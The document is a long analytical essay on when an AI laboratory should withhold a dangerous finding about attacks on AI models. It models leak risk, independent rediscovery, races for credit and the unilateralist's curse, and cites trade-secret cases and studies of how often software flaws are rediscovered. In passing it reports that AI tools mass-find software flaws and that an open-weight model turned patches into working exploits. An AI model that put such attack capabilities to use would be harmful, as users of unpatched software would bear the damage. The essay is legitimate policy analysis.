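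Anthropic relied on six outside security firms to check the accuracy of its reports. They examined 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had engaged the firms itself, and it reported another 3,225 flaws directly to developers without this check. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable indicator, though one that lags because patches take time to write. The ledger, the reviews and the patches together answer much of the blogger's complaint, but they came months after the original claim.

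#### Announcing the rule for holds in advance

A hold can itself reveal information. If a laboratory usually publishes promptly and then stops, outsiders may guess that its latest results are bad or unusually valuable. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models when this happens for a company that releases AI products and controls how often it publishes information about them.

The company knows the true state of its technology, z. The public sees only noisy reports of z, which arrive at random times, and uses them to form an estimate, m. The company chooses λ, the rate at which reports arrive, and everyone can see its choice. When λ is zero, the company is openly on hold.

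Suppose the company announces in advance that it will hold back reports whenever m enters a certain range. The public already knows m, so it learns nothing new when a hold starts. Nobody expects a report during the hold, so the absence of one is no surprise either. Buhai writes that silence in such a window "is not itself a signal". The public's estimate still changes predictably, but without the jumps that new reports would cause.

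This result requires a rule based only on public information. In another version of the model, the rule depends on z, so a hold reveals that z lies in the range the company announced. Buhai also studies short pauses in product news, assumes that the company keeps to its rule, and does not model attackers or dangerous findings.

Suppose a laboratory writes 20 papers a year about attacks on AI models, and two of them are dangerous. If it announces holds only on the two it considers dangerous, thieves learn which papers to steal. If it holds every paper about attacks for three months, a held paper has only a one in ten chance of being dangerous, but the 18 harmless papers also come out three months late.

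### How the chance of a leak grows

A policy of holding papers also gives each one more time to leak. Suppose everyone who knows about a finding has the same small chance p of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. If n people know about it for t months, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With an illustrative p of 0.1%, the chance over six months depends heavily on how many people know:

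| People who know | Chance of a leak in six months |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 200 | 70% |

Doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the number of people. The formula is too simple for theft, since someone who breaks into a server can take every file on it, no matter how many employees have read them. It also keeps p fixed, though p probably rises with the finding's value to a thief.

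That value has risen quickly. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an industry that has hired thousands of people, many of whom move between competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they went public. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has bribed the cleaners, and warns them about strangers who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or attempt seduction.

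Several cases have reached the courts. In January 2026 a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China. Prosecutors had accused him of taking more than 500 confidential files, including designs for the data centres where Google trains its models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system after accepting a job at OpenAI, then deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), the company claims the files could save a competitor years of work. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

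In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record conversations in a company conference room. They allege he hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television, according to *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (Atkins, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that the charge concerned unlawful recording, not theft of trade secrets. In November prosecutors argued that the device had probably captured trade secrets, the technology site iXBT reported in *Бывшего инженера OpenAI заподозрили в краже коммерческих секретов* (2026). The prosecutors did not disclose what it might have recorded.

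Only the Google case has ended in a conviction, and all three concern trade secrets, not findings that a laboratory was withholding for safety. They also can't be used to estimate p, because they include only people who were caught. But they do show that employees can leak a finding, so a laboratory can't protect it just by defending its computers against outsiders.

### When a leak is worse than publication

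When a laboratory publishes a finding, defenders can read it on the same day as attackers. The laboratory can also warn developers beforehand, leave out the working code and explain how to fix the weaknesses. A thief takes none of these precautions, and attackers may have the finding for months before any developer hears of it. The laboratory may not know about the theft either. The result is much the same as if attackers had made the discovery themselves and kept it secret.

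In terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a secretly stolen finding still helps attackers but doesn't help defenders, because nobody warns them and no additional people work on a solution. A leak onto a public website is less bad because defenders can find it too, but they still get no chance to prepare.

The running example can show how large a chance of a leak the laboratory should accept. Let L be the chance that the finding leaks before the test is finished. Suppose at first that a leak helps only attackers. A leaked benign finding is then worth 0, because safety researchers gain nothing from it and the laboratory does not publish it afterwards. A leaked dangerous finding is worth −30, so a leak is worth −6 on average. With a perfect test and the usual 20% loss from delay, waiting is worth:

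(1 − L) × 6.4 − L × 6

This is more than the 2 from publishing now as long as L is below about 35%.

Valuing a leaked benign finding at 0 is pessimistic, because the laboratory could still finish its tests and publish late, for a value of 8. Waiting would then be better as long as the chance of a leak was below 73%. Valuing a leaked dangerous finding at −30 may understate the harm, because that figure already allows for repairs and for the help that publication gives to safety researchers. If a secret theft did 50% more harm, for a value of −45, and a leaked benign finding was still worth 0, waiting would be better only if the chance of a leak was below 29%.

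Delay and leaks reduce the same advantage, so a laboratory that can tolerate either one alone may not be able to tolerate both. The next table returns to the assumption that a leak helps only attackers, with a value of −30 for a dangerous finding:

| Test | Highest acceptable leak chance if delay destroys 20% | If delay destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 35% | 26% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 10% | 24% | 12% |
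| Catches 50%, false alarms 20% | 1.5% | none, publish now |

A laboratory that relied on the weak test would need to be almost certain of keeping its secret. Even if only five people knew it and each had a 0.1% monthly chance of leaking, the risk would exceed the laboratory's limit within six months.

The table also uses the same leak probability for harmless and dangerous findings. Thieves who know what they are looking for will prefer the dangerous ones. If the chance of a leak is 50% for a dangerous finding and 10% for a harmless one, the average is 18%, well below the 35% limit. But with a perfect test, waiting is then worth only 2.76, compared with 4.17 if every finding had an 18% chance of leaking. A team that estimates its risk from how often ordinary company secrets leak will therefore underestimate how likely its dangerous findings are to leak.

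The risk of leaks also weakens the case for sharing the procedure privately. Suppose five people know about it, each with a 0.1% monthly chance of leaking it, and the better imperfect test takes six months. Waiting is worth 4.25. If the laboratory tells 20 more people at other companies, the chance of a leak over those six months rises from 3% to 14%. Even if sharing halves the loss from delay, waiting is then worth 3.71, so the laboratory would do better to tell nobody else.

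The answer changes if the 20 outsiders use the time to prepare defences. If their work reduces the harm of a dangerous finding from 30 to 10, whether the finding is leaked or published by mistake, waiting is worth 4.95. The laboratory should therefore share the procedure with developers who will start repairing their models, and not with people who only want to be kept informed.

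## Findings that others will soon rediscover

A laboratory that keeps a finding secret can still lose the choice of whether to publish it, because another group may make the same finding independently and publish first. Premise 6 then fails. Some researchers conclude that waiting is pointless whenever rediscovery is likely within months, because secrecy would protect nobody for long and would needlessly deprive safety researchers of the finding.

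When others will soon rediscover a finding, withholding it does less good, but so does publishing it early. If another group will publish in March whatever the laboratory does, withholding the paper in January protects people for only two months. Publishing it in January gives safety researchers the finding only two months sooner.

### How rivals change an investment

The standard treatment of rivals comes from the theory of investment. Firms often share an opportunity with competitors, so a firm that waits for better information may lose the market to one of them. Trigeorgis (1991), in *Anticipated competitive entry and early preemptive investment in deferrable projects*, studied how this threat affects the timing of an investment. Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, explain that such models treat an expected rival as a higher constant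 cost of waiting, and a rival who may arrive at any moment as the risk of a sudden drop in profits. In both cases the firm should invest earlier than it would without rivals.

Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, credit Trigeorgis with formalising a comparison with dividends that practitioners already made. Someone who holds an option on a share receives no dividends until they buy the share, so a large dividend is a reason to buy early. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's own model, a firm loses its opportunity entirely if a rival invests first. The opportunity is worth what it would be without the rival, multiplied by the chance of investing before the rival does.

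Pereira and Armada (2004), in *The Optimal Decision to Invest in a Duopoly Market*, show why random arrivals work like a higher discount rate. Their hidden competitors arrive at a constant rate, so the chance of an arrival next month is the same however long the firm has already waited. The equation for the value of waiting adds this rate to the interest rate, and even a fairly remote rival removes much of the reason to wait. In one of their examples, a firm wants the second of two places in a market, and entering would break even at a market income of 2.4. By their formula, the firm should wait for an income of 7.6 if nobody can take its place, but enter at 4.1 if hidden competitors arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, or once in ten years on average.

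Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues object that treating rivals' entry as random does not explain why they enter when they do. Describing rivals who watch and respond to one another takes a different kind of model. Assuming random entry is still a reasonable starting point for a laboratory that has published nothing and does not know who else is working on its problem.

### Why publication differs from investment

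A firm that invests before its rival usually keeps earning something after the rival arrives, and those lasting profits make it worth hurrying. The world gains no comparable lasting benefit when a laboratory publishes a finding first. Once another group has published the same finding, safety researchers and attackers both have it, and events continue much as they would have if the laboratory had never published.

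Public rediscovery limits both the harm caused by publishing and the benefit lost by withholding. It also ends the laboratory's option to delay, because the finding is already public. The standard treatment includes the loss of the option but leaves the value of an investment already made largely intact.

The researchers may be in a position more like the firm's. Credit for a discovery tends to go permanently to whoever publishes first, so they have a personal reason to hurry even if the world gains little from earlier publication. A team should keep this reason separate when it estimates the benefit of publishing.

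### The race between learning and rediscovery

Yearly figures for the running example show how these effects combine. Suppose the search procedure, once public, brings a benefit b of 10 a year. There is a probability p of 0.2 that attackers can use it, in which case it also does harm H of 40 a year. A benign finding is therefore worth 10 a year and a dangerous one −30, the same payoffs as before but spread over time. The figures and calculations are again illustrative.

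Three rates matter. The learning rate m is the chance per year that the laboratory settles whether the finding is dangerous. A learning rate of 2 means that the answer takes six months on average. The rediscovery rate L, the letter used above for the chance of a leak, is the chance per year that another group makes the finding public. The discount rate r reduces the weight of later effects.

Publication makes a difference until someone else publishes the same finding. If others do so at a constant rate of L per year, the chance that nobody else has published after t years is e^(−Lt). Discounting at a yearly rate r multiplies the effects at that time by e^(−rt). Integrating the product of these two factors over all future times gives 1/(r + L). Without discounting, this is 1/L, the average time until rediscovery.

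Publishing now brings an expected b − pH a year for that long, so it is worth:

(b − pH) / (r + L)

A laboratory that waits gains something only if it learns the answer before anyone else publishes. The chance of this is m/(L + m), or m/(r + L + m) after allowing for discounting. It then publishes if the finding is benign, which has probability 1 − p, and the world benefits by b a year until the rediscovery. Because the rediscovery rate is constant, the expected time left is as long as it was at the start. Waiting is therefore worth:

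[m / (r + L + m)] × (1 − p)b / (r + L)

If another group publishes first, the laboratory adds nothing to what would have happened without it, so that outcome counts as 0.

Both values contain the factor 1/(r + L), which cancels when the laboratory compares them. It should wait if:

[m / (r + L + m)] × (1 − p)b > b − pH

With the example's figures and no discounting, the right-hand side is 2 and (1 − p)b is 8, so waiting is better if the chance of learning first is more than 2/8, or 1/4. The chance is that high as long as rediscovery is less than three times as fast as learning.

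The limit of three can also be calculated as p(H − b)/(b − pH). The numerator is the expected yearly loss from publishing a dangerous finding, 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the denominator is the expected yearly gain from publishing now, 2. If this expected gain were zero or negative, publishing now would be no better than never publishing, and waiting would be better at any rediscovery rate.

Premise 6 therefore needs to hold only in part. In this example, a one in four chance that the laboratory can still choose whether to publish when the test result arrives is enough. Waiting can therefore be right even if the test usually takes longer than the rediscovery. If the rediscovery comes first, the laboratory has given up an expected net gain of only 2 a year until then. It can expect 8 a year instead of 2 for the remaining time if the test finishes first.

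A less reliable test has to be faster to justify waiting. With the test that catches 80% of dangerous findings and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, waiting is better only if rediscovery is less than twice as fast as learning. With the test that catches 50% and wrongly flags 20%, rediscovery has to be less than 0.7 times as fast as learning. If this weaker test takes six months on average, the laboratory should use it only if it expects another group to take more than about eight and a half months to publish.

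The same reasoning applies when a rival's schedule is known. Suppose another group will present the finding at a conference in four months. Publishing now brings 2 a year for four months, while publishing after a reassuring test brings 8 a year, on average, for the remaining time. Waiting is better if the test takes less than three months, which is three quarters of the time available.

### What remains at stake

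Rediscovery also changes how much the decision matters. In the next table, the learning rate is still 2 a year, the test is perfect and there is no discounting. The last column subtracts 1.5 for the drawbacks of keeping the secret.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Average time to rediscovery | Publish now | Wait | Gain from waiting | Gain after cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4.0 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
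| 2 | 6 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 2 months | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −1.57 |

In the second row, a dangerous finding would do a net harm of 15 in the six months before rediscovery. The chance of danger is 0.2, so waiting avoids an average harm of 3.0. A benign finding would bring a benefit of 5 over the same six months, and waiting loses half of that, because the test finishes first only half the time. The chance that the finding is benign is 0.8, so the average loss is 2.0. Waiting therefore has a net value of 1.0, as shown in the table.

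The last row shows how publication differs from investment. Suppose a firm faces the same odds and rates, with an interest rate of 10%, but once it starts a project, the yearly gains or losses continue forever, whatever rivals do. Investing at once is worth 20 and waiting is worth about 11.3, so the firm loses about 8.7 by waiting, while the laboratory loses only 0.07. Both should stop waiting at the same ratio of rediscovery to learning, but beyond that ratio only the firm has a strong reason to hurry.

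The likelihood that someone else will soon publish a finding is a weak argument for publishing it today. The sooner others will rediscover it, the less difference the decision makes, and the smaller the benefit of publishing now.

But keeping a finding secret for two months may cost nearly as much as keeping it secret for a year, because the laboratory must restrict access to files, run tests and answer suspicious outsiders in either case. With a fixed cost of 1.5, the laboratory should still wait if rediscovery is two years away on average, but it should publish if rediscovery is six months away. The dividing line is about seven months, compared with two months if secrecy cost nothing. The sound version of the objection is therefore that withholding may not be worth the trouble when others are close behind.

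The team will probably be unsure how close others are to rediscovering the finding. Suppose it thinks the rediscovery rate is either 0.5 or 6, with even odds. If we ignore the drawbacks of secrecy, waiting gains 8.8 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 4.4. If the team used the average rate of 3.25 instead, it would calculate a gain of only 0.3 and decide that secrecy wasn't worthwhile. Averaging the rates understates the gain because the team's decision matters much more if rediscovery is slow. A team that can't tell which case it is in should give the slow case more weight than its probability alone suggests.

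### Effects that outlast rediscovery

In the model, the world after rediscovery is the same whoever published first. This is often wrong, and the errors favour publishing in some cases and delay in others.

Early publication can do harm that continues after others would have published. Criminals who read the procedure two months early might use the time to build a service around it and recruit customers. Suppose this adds a lasting harm of 5 if the finding is dangerous. Publishing now then causes an extra 1.0 of harm on average, and a shorter lead doesn't reduce that figure unless it leaves the criminals too little time to set up the service. In the table's third row, where the two choices were equal, waiting becomes better by 1.0.

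Lasting benefits have the opposite effect. Suppose a standards body votes next month, and a benign finding would bring a permanent benefit of 5 if the members read about it in time. Publishing now is then worth up to 4.0 more, which is large compared with the other values in the same row. A team that expects rediscovery within weeks should therefore look for anything permanent that will happen in those weeks, because almost nothing else is at stake.

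Defences built during the lead also remain useful after another group publishes. Suppose the laboratory tells developers about its procedure in confidence, and their early repairs would prevent a harm of 10 that a dangerous finding would otherwise do after rediscovery. If repairs and rediscovery each take six months on average, the repairs have an even chance of being ready in time. They are then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.0. In the second row of the table, this turns the net loss of 0.5, which includes the harm from secrecy, into a gain of 0.5, as long as telling the developers does not cause a leak.

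The model fits worst when a finding carries an acceleration hazard. Suppose the laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, six months before another group would have published it. Other researchers will spend those months building on the method and on each other's results, so the field will still be further ahead than it would have been when the six months are over. If the early publication brought all subsequent progress forward by two months, the world might have two months less to prepare for a dangerous system years later, and 1/(r + L) would not measure that loss.

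If others will soon rediscover a method, a short lead still does less harm than a long one. But hardly any test can show how the industry will use the method, so the laboratory is unlikely to beat its competitors. The case for withholding the method must rest on the expected harm of publishing it at all, or on safety work that others can finish during the delay.

### Rediscovery in secret

The other group may not publish what it found. A criminal who rediscovers the search procedure has no reason to write a paper about it, and an intelligence agency may have good reason not to. If attackers rediscover the procedure in secret, the laboratory's silence no longer keeps it from them, but still keeps defenders from learning that something needs repair.

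Suppose some attackers already have a dangerous finding, and let q be the share of its harm that attackers would cause even if the laboratory did not publish it. Publishing then causes only the rest of the harm, so the expected gain from publishing now rises from b − pH to b − p(1 − q)H a year. The value of waiting does not change, as long as the laboratory would still withhold a finding that proved dangerous.

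| Share of harm that would happen anyway | Expected yearly gain from publishing now | Waiting is better while rediscovery is slower than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3 times the learning rate |
| 25% | 4 | the learning rate |
| 50% | 6 | a third of the learning rate |
| 75% or more | 8 or more | never |

At 75%, publishing even a finding that proved dangerous would do no net harm, because its yearly benefit of 10 would equal the added harm of 10. The laboratory would publish whatever the test showed, so premise 4 fails and the test has no value.

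Secret rediscovery changes the decision much more than public rediscovery does, because it reduces the harm that silence can prevent without reducing the benefit of publishing, whereas public rediscovery reduces both. Secret rediscovery is also harder to detect, since a team can search for papers but can only guess at what attackers know. The two are probably related, because attackers could probably reach a finding that several honest groups reach within a few months.

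The table is too favourable to publication if few attackers already have the finding. A government agency might use it against a handful of targets, whereas a public paper would give it to thousands of criminals. In that case q is small even though the finding is no longer a secret.

### How soon others find the same thing

There is little direct evidence about how quickly AI researchers rediscover one another's unpublished methods, because nobody can date a finding that its holder never disclosed. The best-known recent case is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but withheld the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to train its own reasoning model, R1.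 A newsletter from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

About four months passed between OpenAI's preview and DeepSeek's paper. OpenAI must have had its method before the preview, so the time from discovery to rediscovery was longer. The preview also showed everyone that the approach worked, which probably shortened the gap. Because OpenAI never published its method, outsiders can't check how closely DeepSeek's matches it. The case is better evidence of how soon others find a withheld method once they know it works than of how long rediscovery takes without that knowledge.

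For a broader measure, the research organisation Epoch AI compares whole models using an index that combines many tests of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. The lag in cyber capabilities was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026.

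A laboratory can use the four-month lag to estimate roughly how long a capability will remain out of reach of people who need a model they can download. This matters for a finding that is dangerous only in combination with a strong model without safeguards. The lag is a poor estimate of the average time to rediscovery, because a developer can match another company's scores by using a different method, more computing power, or the other model's answers as training data. The leading company's method may then stay unknown for years after its advantage has gone. Rediscovery can also take less than four months, because a competitor may have found the same method before either company released a model.

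#### Software flaws before AI tools

Computer security has better records of rediscovery, because developers list reported flaws and note when two people report the same one. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicates among 2,679 flaws, most of them serious, in four software projects. It treated a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
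|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

When a flaw was reported again, the second report usually came soon after the first. The average gap for Android was just under a month and a half. For Chrome, rediscoveries were most common in the first week, and only 10 of 195 came more than six months after the first report. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two groups found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the 3.5% is probably too low.

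The figure of a month and a half excludes the nearly four-fifths of Android flaws that nobody reported twice, so it isn't the average time to rediscovery. But the records also miss rediscoveries that would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret, because developers were repairing the flaws and later researchers couldn't find those already fixed. When a laboratory withholds a finding and nothing is repaired, others have longer to rediscover it.

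*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a RAND Corporation study of about 200 software flaws that their holders had kept secret. Methods of exploiting them lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, according to The Intercept (2017), and neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the software predicted how long a method would last. Outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a year, according to the Black Hat conference slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. At that rate, about 97% of six-month tests would finish before a rediscovery.

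The slides offer two explanations for such a low rate. The flaws may be hard to find, in which case a secret is likely to last. Or software may contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, and disclosing one would protect users only modestly because attackers could use another. If the second explanation also held for weak spots in a model, publishing one of them would do less good than publishing the search procedure that finds them all.

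Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and may not have been typical. The collection also shows how often secret flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often adversaries find them and stay silent. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence on that question, but it covers only five flaws, far too few for an estimate. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked five serious flaws that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use, and somebody else had already exploited one of them.

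#### Software flaws found with AI

These rates date from before researchers could ask an AI system to look for flaws, and by 2026 several maintainers of open-source software thought the rates no longer applied. Greg KH (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported that different groups were sending the Linux kernel's developers the same flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Clemens Lang of Red Hat said he had also seen several groups using language models find the same flaw before its planned disclosure. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws were reported more than once. The invalid reports did not repeat, so the duplicates do not seem to come from AI tools making the same mistake.

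In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained that duplicate reports had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that flaws found with AI tend to surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". According to Tom's Hardware, people who report to the list cannot see what others have sent. They could not have copied earlier reports from it, so the duplicates are good evidence of separate discovery.

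A security researcher named Anand had a similar experience outside Linux, according to The Decoder. In April he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop check out without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If ten honest people find a flaw, he asked, how many others find it and say nothing? The reports came about four days apart on average. By the rule of three, a laboratory with a finding rediscovered that often should wait only for a test that takes less than two weeks, and the limit would be shorter if it counted the people who kept quiet.

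Not everyone reports so much duplication. In a message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), signed by the AI bug-finding company ROI AI, the writer reports sending about a dozen flaws to a major project and says nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. The other accounts are mostly impressions from people overwhelmed by reports, and Bagnall's figure of a third is a guess, so they can't show how much the rate has risen since 2017. Anand also chose his case because it was striking.

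Under new guidance, the Linux kernel's maintainers generally treat flaws found with AI as public, because secrecy achieves little if many people can find the same flaw with common tools, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026). This is a reasonable response to frequent secret rediscovery. It also risks less harm than it would for most AI findings, since the maintainers can often repair a flaw in days.

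Bagnall gives a reason to keep some coordination, which is that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a patch, so it matters more that everyone installs the patch at the same time. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports him. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security patches for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A laboratory that shares a finding so developers can prepare defences may therefore reveal it through those defences, unless they reach users quickly.

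#### What this means for the search procedure

Anyone can search a program's code for flaws with the same tools. The individual weak spots in a published model are like software flaws in this respect, and other people may find them in days. Other groups will discover the procedure for finding them only if they ask a similar question and try a similar approach. Rediscovery rates for software flaws are therefore a poor guide to how long the procedure will stay secret, though they are a reasonable guide to how soon others will find the weak spots.

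The laboratory's best evidence of how soon others will rediscover a finding is probably its own record of how it made the finding. If a researcher got the procedure by asking a commercial AI model to improve on a published attack, others can do the same, and some of them will be attackers. Suppose the team therefore expects a public rediscovery in six months on average and thinks half the harm would happen anyway. With a six-month test, publishing now is worth 3.0 and waiting is worth 2.0, even before counting the drawbacks of secrecy. If the procedure instead came from two years' work with internal training records that no other group has, the average time to rediscovery might be two years or more, and secret rediscovery would be unlikely. Waiting would then be better by at least 8.8.

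## When several groups hold the same finding

The previous calculations treat rediscovery as random, but other groups also choose when to publish. If five groups hold the same finding, all five lose the option to wait once any one of them publishes. Each may also publish before it is ready for fear that a rival will publish first, which economists call preemption.

Preemption requires a prize for being first, which for researchers is usually credit.

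### Racing for credit

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time. Each keeps it secret, so neither knows whether the other has had it yet. Each then decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. Up to a point, a more mature paper earns its author more, but whoever publishes second gets little. In an earlier version, Bobtcheff and colleagues (2013) give the example of Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a complete account of natural selection. When a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace reached him in 1858, he decided to publish a short sketch instead.

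In the simplest case, a researcher should keep working as long as another month of testing raises the value of being first by a larger percentage than a rival's chance of publishing in that month. Suppose another month would add 10% to a paper's value at the start, 5% after three months and 2% after six. The researcher should publish after three months if the rival has a 5% chance of publishing each month, and at once if the chance is 10%.

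In this model, researchers who get better at finding ideas publish sooner, because a rival is more likely to have had the same idea. But researchers who get better at developing ideas wait longer, because each month of work gains them more. Being able to test for safety may not make them wait longer, because a team that learns its finding is too dangerous to publish gets no credit for it, so a team that wants credit has less reason to run the test.

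The yearly figures for the search procedure can show how much credit it takes to reverse a decision to wait. Suppose the first group to publish gains a permanent credit, which the team counts on the same scale as the other benefits. Publishing now earns it for certain. Waiting earns it only if the test finishes before a rival publishes and shows that the finding is benign. With a perfect test that takes six months on average, and no cost of secrecy:

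| Average time to rediscovery | Gain from waiting, ignoring credit | Chance of credit after waiting | Publishing now is better if credit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.8 | 64% | 24.4 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 0 | 20% | 0 |

In the second row, the team would publish too early if it valued the credit as much as two months of a benign finding's benefit to the world. These figures are again illustrative.

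Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured the effect of such races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public database scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data resolve. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts available before the work began, including the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race with another team than projects at the 10th. Researchers finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

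Hill and Stein controlled for complexity because important proteins might be harder to work on, but this made little difference to the result. They also looked at government-funded groups tasked with covering a wide range of proteins. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. Quality fell less with potential in these groups, as expected if competition causes the fall. Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. The scientists expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks on a competitive project.

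Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A laboratory that skips its safety tests may not be able to correct the mistake this way, because a dangerous paper stays public even after a better one appears. The study measured scientific quality, not safety, so it is only indirect evidence about such tests. But it suggests that the pressure to hurry is greatest for the most important findings.

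### When rivals hold back together

Competition can lengthen delay as well as shorten it. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each pay a fixed sum to start research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls over time. Once a firm starts, it succeeds at a random moment. If one firm starts first, the other risks losing the patent for as long as it waits, so it has a reason to start sooner. The first firm may therefore set off a race that it might have preferred to postpone. Because both firms foresee this, they may wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints.

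Both firms will wait until the moment that is best for them jointly only if starting first is never worth more to either of them than waiting together until then. Otherwise, one will start early. Even when the condition holds, a firm that expects its rival to start may start first in self-defence, though Weeds thinks joint waiting is more reasonable to expect because both firms do better. The firms in her model know all the relevant figures about each other, but rival laboratories rarely do.

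A race for credit usually fails the condition, because a paper establishes priority on the day it appears, whereas a firm in Weeds's model gains only a head start by moving first. In her introduction, she describes a prize like priority, which goes entirely to the first mover. Waiting then has no value for two equal firms, and one of them invests as soon as doing so is barely profitable.

The condition is more plausible for the decision to start dangerous research than for the decision to publish. Two laboratories might each hold off on automating the search for weak spots because if either started, the other would too. The condition might also hold for publication if being first brought little benefit. For example, if each laboratory expected its rival to release working code within days of its publishing the method and take most of the attention, both would have a reason to keep quiet.

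### The most optimistic holder

Premature publication does not require a race for credit. Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic of several well-meaning holders decides for all. Suppose publication would be a mistake, and each of N holders has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups hold the finding and each has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. This assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same misleading experiment, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance will be closer to 10%.

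Testing does not remove the problem if each holder acts on its own result. Suppose several laboratories hold the search procedure, and each runs the test that catches 80% of dangerous findings and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. Their errors are independent, and all of them finish after one period. The table uses the earlier payoffs, under which publishing now is worth 2, to compare three rules for deciding afterwards:

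| Laboratories | Any laboratory may publish after its own test passes | Publish if more than half the tests pass | Publish only if every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 5.60 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 6.00 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 6.35 | 2.23 |

If ten laboratories act separately, a dangerous finding has an 89% chance of passing at least one laboratory's test. Waiting is then worth less than publishing at once, because the delay loses benefit and prevents little harm. If the ten vote on their combined results, waiting is worth almost as much as it would be with a perfect test.

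The last column shows the opposite mistake, withholding a benign finding, which Bostrom and colleagues also count as part of the curse. If any holder can block publication, the most pessimistic one decides. With ten laboratories, a benign finding has only a 35% chance of passing every test.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning, although they may not know who the others are, and sharing may spread the dangerous information. They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A holder who is about to publish should ask what the finding is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and decided not to publish. In one of their examples, the finding's true value and each holder's error both have a standard deviation of one unit. A lone holder should publish if its estimate is above zero, but each of two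 holders should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is at least 1.

Groups that still disagree about whether to publish can defer to a collective decision by following an existing institution, holding a majority vote, or publishing only if they think a majority would vote for it. In 1974 American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. The US biosecurity board's review of the influenza papers likewise replaced separate judgments with a collective one.

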